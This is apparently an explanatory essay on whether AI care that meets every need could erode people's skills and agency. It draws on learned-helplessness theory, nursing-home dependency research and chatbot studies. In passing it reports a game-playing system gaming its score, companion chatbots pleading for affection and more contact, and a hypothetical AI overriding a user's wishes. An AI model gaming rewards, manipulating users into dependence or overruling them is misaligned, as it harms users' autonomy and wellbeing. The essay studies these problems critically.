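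In laboratory experiments, researchers decide what the AI helps with, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people choose. They used software that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. They looked for conversations that might lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values.

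Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but with so many users, that is still a lot of people. The cases were concentrated in topics such as relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, people asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner over 50 or 100 exchanges, and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

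Such a person has handed over a task that she could probably do herself, and she gets no practice at it. But Sharma and colleagues did not set out to measure lost ability. They do not count someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS as disempowered, since she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person did next. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people giving ratings may also have changed.

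Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences, so if users reward an AI for taking over, training can make it take over more. Hurried carers have a similar incentive to take over.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent. Participants described dependence as a mixture of constant use, wanting to save effort and handing tasks over, and mentioned fading abilities and lower confidence. Yet those who felt dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which use concepts from addiction. They also agreed more strongly than the other participants that they used AI to improve their abilities.

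The survey is the weakest evidence about ability, because nobody tested what these young people could do. Some may feel that their writing has got worse because they now compare it with a chatbot's. The survey is more useful as a sign that a measure of addiction can miss what people mean by dependence, since someone who can no longer write a difficult letter alone may not crave the chatbot.

AI researchers have given the subject little attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to thinking and mental health, and none on loss of skill. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the relevant work appears in psychology and medical journals, but the share is still very small.

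### Coding a chatbot's replies as Baltes coded carers

Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for their possible harm, while Baltes recorded what a carer did in the seconds after a resident acted dependently or independently. Baltes's method could also work for chatbots. A researcher would code each user message as an attempt or a request, and each reply as encouragement, a hint or a finished piece of work.

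Suppose a man shows a chatbot his draft of a letter to his landlord. The chatbot might point out two unclear sentences or write a complete new letter. If it wrote new letters almost as often when people shared a draft as when they asked for a letter, it would be taking over from people who were managing, as staff did in the second Pennsylvania home. Researchers would also have to compare the replies with what the man wanted, because he may have shared the draft hoping for a better one.

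A typical chatbot responds only when someone writes to it, which is a difference from a human carer that coding its replies would not reveal. A carer who sees a resident buttoning her blouse can say something kind, but a man who writes and posts a letter on his own gets no response from the chatbot.

The rehabilitation trials also don't show how a robot that washed or dressed an old person would affect her ability to care for herself. Their robots gave exercise sessions of a few minutes to a couple of hours, after which patients went back to managing their own clothes as best they could. A robot that dressed her every morning would remove her need to dress herself. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test how well she dressed without the robot before it arrived and again some months later. They could also compare this robot with one that does up fewer buttons as she does more,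 and helps only when she is stuck.

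## What the mechanisms predict for people cared for by an all-capable AI

Nobody has tested what happens to people when a machine can meet their every need better than they can, because no such machine exists. The nearest evidence comes from animals given free food, nursing-home residents, stroke patients using robots, and people who had access to a chatbot for a few minutes. Predictions about an all-capable AI are therefore inferences, some of which go much further beyond the evidence than others.

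In a hypothetical case, an AI runs the home, money and medical care of Ruth, who is 40 and healthy. In one version, the AI serves her breakfast every morning just when she wants it, without her asking. In another, it cooks the same breakfast when she asks. She eats equally well in both, but the contingency between asking and eating is zero in the first and close to 1 in the second.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and by the same reasoning Ruth doesn't control a breakfast that comes unasked. If she asks for it, she is in control even though the AI does the cooking. Unlike contingency, this definition also covers deciding what one wants.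 If the AI proposes a plan every morning and Ruth always agrees, all her requests succeed, but she has stopped setting the goals.

The table gives each mechanism's prediction for Ruth and a result that would count against it.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original helplessness theory | Learning that nothing one does changes what happens, good or bad | If everything comes unasked, she is slow to try things, and slow to learn what works, in new situations | People who get everything unasked learn new tasks as fast as people who got the same things by asking |
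| 2016 revision | Prolonged aversive events that one can't control | Comfort does no harm in itself, but she may cope badly with a long ordeal if she has never brought one to an end | Comfortable people become passive without any ordeal, or sheltered people cope with ordeals as well as others |
| Learned dependency | Dependence brings attention and independence doesn't | If the AI is attentive only when she needs something, she does less for herself | She does as much for herself as someone whose AI is equally attentive either way |
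| Learned industriousness | Rewards that follow hard work make effort less unpleasant | If rewards take no work, effort feels worse in everything she does | After a year of easy rewards, people still choose tasks as hard as before |
| Disuse | Lack of practice | She loses the abilities that the AI exercises in her place | Abilities she hasn't used for years are intact |

### Where the two helplessness theories disagree

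Under the original theory, if food, money and entertainment arrive whatever Ruth does, she learns that acting is pointless and takes that expectation into new situations. This happens even though her life is pleasant, and she may not be unhappy about it.

Under the 2016 revision, passivity is a reaction to prolonged aversive events, so a good breakfast shouldn't cause it. If Ruth stays in bed until breakfast arrives, she is saving herself trouble, and the revision predicts that she will get up as soon as something depends on it. The experiments with free rewards fit this prediction better, because the harm they found was usually weak or absent. But none of them tested anything like complete care. Animals with free food still had to groom themselves and deal with their cage-mates, and the experiments mostly lasted days or weeks. The revision is the better guide to a few months of comfortable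 care, but neither theory has much evidence about 30 years of it.

The original theory is also harder to apply than it seems, because it requires that Ruth lack control, and she can hardly lack it when the AI takes instructions. She can ask for porridge or tell the AI to leave the kitchen alone. The theory would apply only if the AI ignored what she said or she had stopped saying anything.

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025), Brian Christian, who also worked on the chatbot experiments with Liu, uses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) to ask what good care by a machine would be. In the story, people live alone in small rooms and a global Machine supplies their needs. When the main character mentions on a video call that she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling and treats her while she lies powerless. A story can't show how people would react, but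 this one helps distinguish a machine that obeys people from one that only provides for them.

Both theories imply that an AI that overrules people for their own good is more dangerous than one that indulges them. Suppose Ruth wants to sit with a dying friend who has a dangerous infection, and the AI keeps the door locked whatever she says. If her distress lasts for weeks, she is going through a prolonged aversive event that she can't control. The original theory predicts that she will learn she is helpless, and the revision predicts that nothing will suppress her default passivity.

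A yoked experiment could distinguish between the theories. For six months, an AI would provide meals, errands and entertainment to one group on request, and each person's partner would get the same things at the same times without asking. Everyone would then learn an unfamiliar task alone, so that lost practice could not explain a difference. The original theory predicts that the partners would learn more slowly, and the revision predicts no difference. It would be difficult to keep the partners comfortable, because their meals would arrive when someone else was hungry, which isn't benevolent care.

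### A life without ordeals

The revision also gives reason to worry about Ruth, because Baratta and colleagues doubted that a person with only good experiences could be immunized against stress. If the AI removed every trouble before Ruth noticed it, she would be fine until it failed, and might then break down in a crisis that other people could handle.

But by 40 she has probably been ill, failed at things and recovered. If early control protects people as it protected young male rats, she already had some protection when the AI arrived. A child who grows up with the AI may have none, so the prediction is stronger for children. Baratta and colleagues give the example of a girl who falls off her skateboard. They think she should work out what went wrong and adjust her technique, not just learn to avoid skateboards. If an AI caught her every time, she would avoid the bruises but have no falls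 to learn from.

Whether the AI waits to be asked might matter a great deal. Suppose Ruth gets toothache, tells the AI, and is free of pain a minute later. She has ended an aversive event through her own action, as a rat does by turning its wheel. An AI that treats toothache on request might therefore help to immunize her against helplessness, while one that prevents all toothache could not.

However, control protected the rats only when they had learned the response in a goal-directed way. Baratta and colleagues point out that a new action usually starts out goal-directed and becomes a habit with practice, as stopping at a red light does. Ruth would call the AI about toothache, tax bills and quarrels alike, and using one response for every kind of trouble seems very likely to become a habit. It is also unknown whether an animal gains any protection by summoning a helper.

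### Would an AI behave like Baltes's carers?

The carers Baltes observed had reasons for rewarding dependence, and an AI would share only some of them.

| Reason to take over | Human carer | All-capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | Dressing someone is faster than watching her dress | None, since it has no shift to finish and nobody else waiting |
| Low expectations | May judge people by age and appearance | Could check what each person managed yesterday, but may have picked up stereotypes from human writing |
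| Fear of blame | A fall brings complaints, and a slow loss of ability doesn't | Its developer may be in the same position |
| Wish to please | Residents have little say in how carers are trained | Users' approval may directly shape its training |
| Money | A carer earns no more if a resident needs her more | Its developer may earn more if people use it more |

An AI's patience could help a lot, because encouraging people with severe dementia to dress themselves took the Pittsburgh carers much more time. An AI with robot hands could pass Ruth's mother her blouse the right way round and wait 20 minutes for each button. It could also remember which buttons she could do last week, and help only with the ones she can't manage today.

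An all-capable AI's attention would also be unlimited, which weakens Baltes's mechanism. A nursing-home resident may wait to be washed because waiting brings her company. If an AI keeps Ruth company all day whatever she does, she gains no company by being dependent. She would gain it only if the AI's attention were scarce or depended on her needing something.

Training is the main reason to expect an AI to take over anyway. Christian describes how researchers changed the way they tell AI systems what to do. At first they wrote a numerical score for the system to maximize. This often went wrong. For example, a system that earned points in a boat-racing game left the course and kept circling a harbour to collect bonuses. Researchers then developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches what a person does, infers what she wants and helps her get it. More recently they have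 used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two responses they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

Systems trained by watching people may mistake tiredness for preference. If Ruth is worn out and leaves the cooking to the AI for a week, it may conclude that she doesn't want to cook, and it may start dinner before she gets to the kitchen. She then cooks even less, which seems to confirm the conclusion. Christian gives a similar warning about compulsive gamblers, whose behaviour would lead such a system to help them gamble.

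Training on approval has a different weakness because people usually judge a response soon after reading it. At that point they can see that a finished letter is better than two suggestions for improving a draft, but not how either will affect the writer's ability over the next year.

A small invented calculation illustrates the problem. Complete help gets 9 points for approval and costs the person 2 points of later ability. A hint gets 6 points for approval and adds 3 points of ability. If a point of ability counts *w* times as much as a point of approval, the totals are

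complete help = 9 − 2*w*, and a hint = 6 + 3*w*

The hint scores higher only if *w* is more than 0.6. Training on immediate approval alone sets *w* to zero, so the system learns to give complete help. Making the system more capable would not change that and would probably make complete help more attractive.

Liu and colleagues compare this with a mentor whose student keeps bringing coding problems. After a few, a good mentor notices that the student is only learning to ask for help, and changes the kind of help. Liu and colleagues think adding a teaching mode to a chatbot would be a superficial remedy, because people would still be tempted to hand their work over. They want developers to train AI to improve what people can later do without it, which means raising *w* in the calculation.

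Some AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, already do worse than Baltes's carers in Pennsylvania, whom nobody accused of pleading with residents to stay dependent. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them, made affection conditional on how much the user put into the relationship, and kept pushing for more contact. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. These are users' own accounts of products designed for attachment, so they don't show what assistants in general do.

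An all-capable AI would have less justification for following the dependency-support script than a nursing assistant with 15 residents. Whether it did so would depend mostly on what its developer trained it to do, and training on approval favours the script.

### Abilities the AI makes unnecessary

Loss of skill through disuse is the safest prediction, because it doesn't depend on what Ruth believes or how the AI responds to her. If she stops cooking, driving and doing sums, she will get worse at them. The chatbot experiments suggest that people start to lose a little skill within minutes of taking ready-made answers, though other explanations are possible.

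Chin and colleagues think that delegating a task does no harm if the helper is reliable and the lost skill seldom matters. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but anyone can buy matches, so people are better at lighting fires than they used to be. They also describe research by Randazzo and colleagues (2025) on management consultants who used AI. Consultants who gave it selected parts of a job improved in their own field, and those who worked closely with it throughout became better at using AI. Those who handed over whole tasks gained neither kind of skill. These results may partly reflect differences between the consultants in each group, but they suggest that whether people gain skills when working with AI can depend on how they use it.

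Unlike lighting a fire, noticing mistakes is an ability Ruth needs most when the AI fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases in which people's dealings with AI agents failed, and 54 of them involved unhealthy dependence. In some of those 54, people who were supposed to supervise an agent stopped after months without trouble. The cases are all failures, so they don't show how common this is among users. Still, if supervisors who know that an AI makes mistakes stop checking it, Ruth is unlikely to check one that hasn't made a mistake in ten years.

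Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness predicts a broader loss. Ruth has plenty of control, since the AI does whatever she asks, but she does almost no work for what she gets. If effort becomes more unpleasant when nothing rewards it, she may find it harder to practise the cello, even though the AI leaves her all day to do it. Christian counters the common hope that people freed from chores will turn to the arts with Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950). In the story, a boy whose automated house ties his shoes and brushes his teeth is cross because his father has removed the machine that painted pictures for him. The experiments behind Eisenberger's theory were brief, so applying it to a lifetime of easy rewards is little more than a reasonable guess.

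Christian is more concerned that people will forget how to look after each other. He argues that true care must enable people to care for one another and, where possible, to stop needing care. Forster's Machine fails that standard, although it keeps everyone fed. He accepts that care at the end of life can't aim at independence in the same way.

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse's paper *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (AGI-26) treats caring as a set of skills, including being struck by what matters, putting it into words, taking a stand on it without being certain, and working with others to act on it. Rousse argues that AI could wear these skills away by catering to people's whims, offering them a menu of choices or supplying friendships without friction. He warns that human life could lose its meaning, not that people will die out.

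If caring is a skill, the argument from disuse applies to it. Someone who has never had to comfort a friend, because the friend's AI does it better, will probably be clumsy when she tries. But Rousse admits that his summary is very general, and neither he nor Christian has measured whether people with more help care less for others. They could also care more. A daughter who no longer has to wash her mother and sort her pills may have more patience for sitting and talking with her.

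### What developers' rules say about reliance

Some developers have published rules for their models that bear on these predictions. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI describes its assistant as a tool to empower users and aims to maximize their autonomy as far as is safe. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on a new section about users' ties to the rest of the world, which tells models to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy.

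These rules mainly address attachment, and should stop an assistant from pleading with a user not to leave. They would help less with a man whose assistant writes every letter he could have written himself, because he is neither isolated nor emotionally attached to it.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models come closer to his case. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support too. Baltes would probably have recognized the idea, since she came to think that an old person could sensibly choose to depend on others for some things.

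Ruth might endorse the help every morning and still regret the result. Having dinner made for her tonight does her no harm that she can notice, but after ten years she may no longer be able to cook, and no one will have asked her whether she wanted that.

Good advice from an AI may also have little effect, even if the AI perfectly follows a rule about real-world ties. Sharma and colleagues examined summaries of 3,850 conversations in which people showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude. Some users avoided other sources of support that the AI had recommended, and some kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own.

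The AI could refuse to help. Christian considers what might justify a carer in refusing, as when a parent stops a child from pushing something metal into a socket. The carer may have her own wishes, be thinking of the child's future self, put the child's deeper goals ahead of a passing impulse, or know what is good for the child. None of these reasons applies easily to a healthy woman of 40 like Ruth who wants dinner. If the AI refused to cook so that she stayed in practice, it would take away the control she has through asking, and both helplessness theories give reasons to be wary of that. It would be better for Ruth to decide in advance which tasks she wants to keep doing, and for the AI to remind her of that decision when she is tired but still cook if she insists.

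### Why healthy people might come to little harm

Most of Baltes's evidence concerns people of about 80 who already needed some care. Ruth is strong, can leave the house and can relearn most things she forgets, so there is good reason to expect her losses to be slower and more reversible than theirs. A resident who stops walking may never walk again, but a healthy adult who has forgotten how to cook can probably learn again in a few weeks.

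Ruth's good health is a weaker reason to expect no losses at all. Healthy people let a robot take over on a treadmill, and healthy people did worse at fractions after a chatbot had given them answers. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, some young adults described turning to a chatbot first in many situations, and one felt slightly distressed when no chatbot was available to double-check with. Also, if 40 years of full care leave Ruth weaker and less practised at 80 than she would otherwise have been, she will have less strength and skill to spare at the age when losses become permanent.

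People may also set themselves challenges. They run marathons although cars are faster, and play chess although computers beat them. Chosen hardship might immunize them against helplessness, because a runner in pain can end it at any moment by stopping, which is as much control as any rat had in the experiments. Chin and colleagues note that AI can also widen the range of goals people can pursue. For example, a woman who could never have afforded a film crew might make a film.

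It is uncertain how many people would take on challenges that an AI could handle for them. Animals often work for food they could have free, but less so when the work is hard, and Americans who received a guaranteed income spent most of the time they gained on leisure. A challenge is also harder to stick to when people can get complete help just by asking, because giving up takes almost no effort.

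Other people would still respond to Ruth. If her friends praise her cooking and her son asks her to teach him, she has reasons to keep cooking that don't depend on the AI. Baltes's residents, by contrast, had few visitors, and staff gave them little encouragement to look after themselves. There may also be more human care in future. In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney worry about AI companies' talk of care, but they note that in June 2026 OpenAI recommended helping displaced workers move into human-centred work, especially care.

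This protection depends on people continuing to turn to each other, and some already do this less. Milton and colleagues found that some young adults went to a chatbot for support because they didn't want to bother anyone. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, some of the most reliant users had dismissed their families as unhelpful. If everyone has an AI that cooks better than Ruth, her friends may stop coming to dinner, and she would lose both their company and their praise.

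The last defence is that a lost skill doesn't matter if help never fails. "Never" is a demanding condition over a lifetime. Suppose the AI fails for a whole day with a probability of one in 10,000, independently from day to day. Over 40 years, or 14,600 days, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.9999^14,600 ≈ 0.77

If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, the chance of at least one failure in 40 years is about 1.5 per cent. One day without help would hardly hurt a healthy adult, who could eat bread until the AI was working again. A failure of several months would be far more dangerous, and it might affect everyone at once. Chin and colleagues point out that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one of them could affect many customers together. A neighbour can step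 in when a human carer falls ill, but neighbours who have relied on the same AI for 40 years won't be able to cook for anyone when it fails.

Perfectly reliable help would ensure only that Ruth gets her dinner. The comparison with matches works for skills that people value for their results, such as making fire by rubbing sticks together, which hardly anyone misses. But if Ruth loved cooking, she has lost something even if she never goes hungry. She may have given it up because she preferred playing the cello, or because the AI always had dinner ready before she thought about it.
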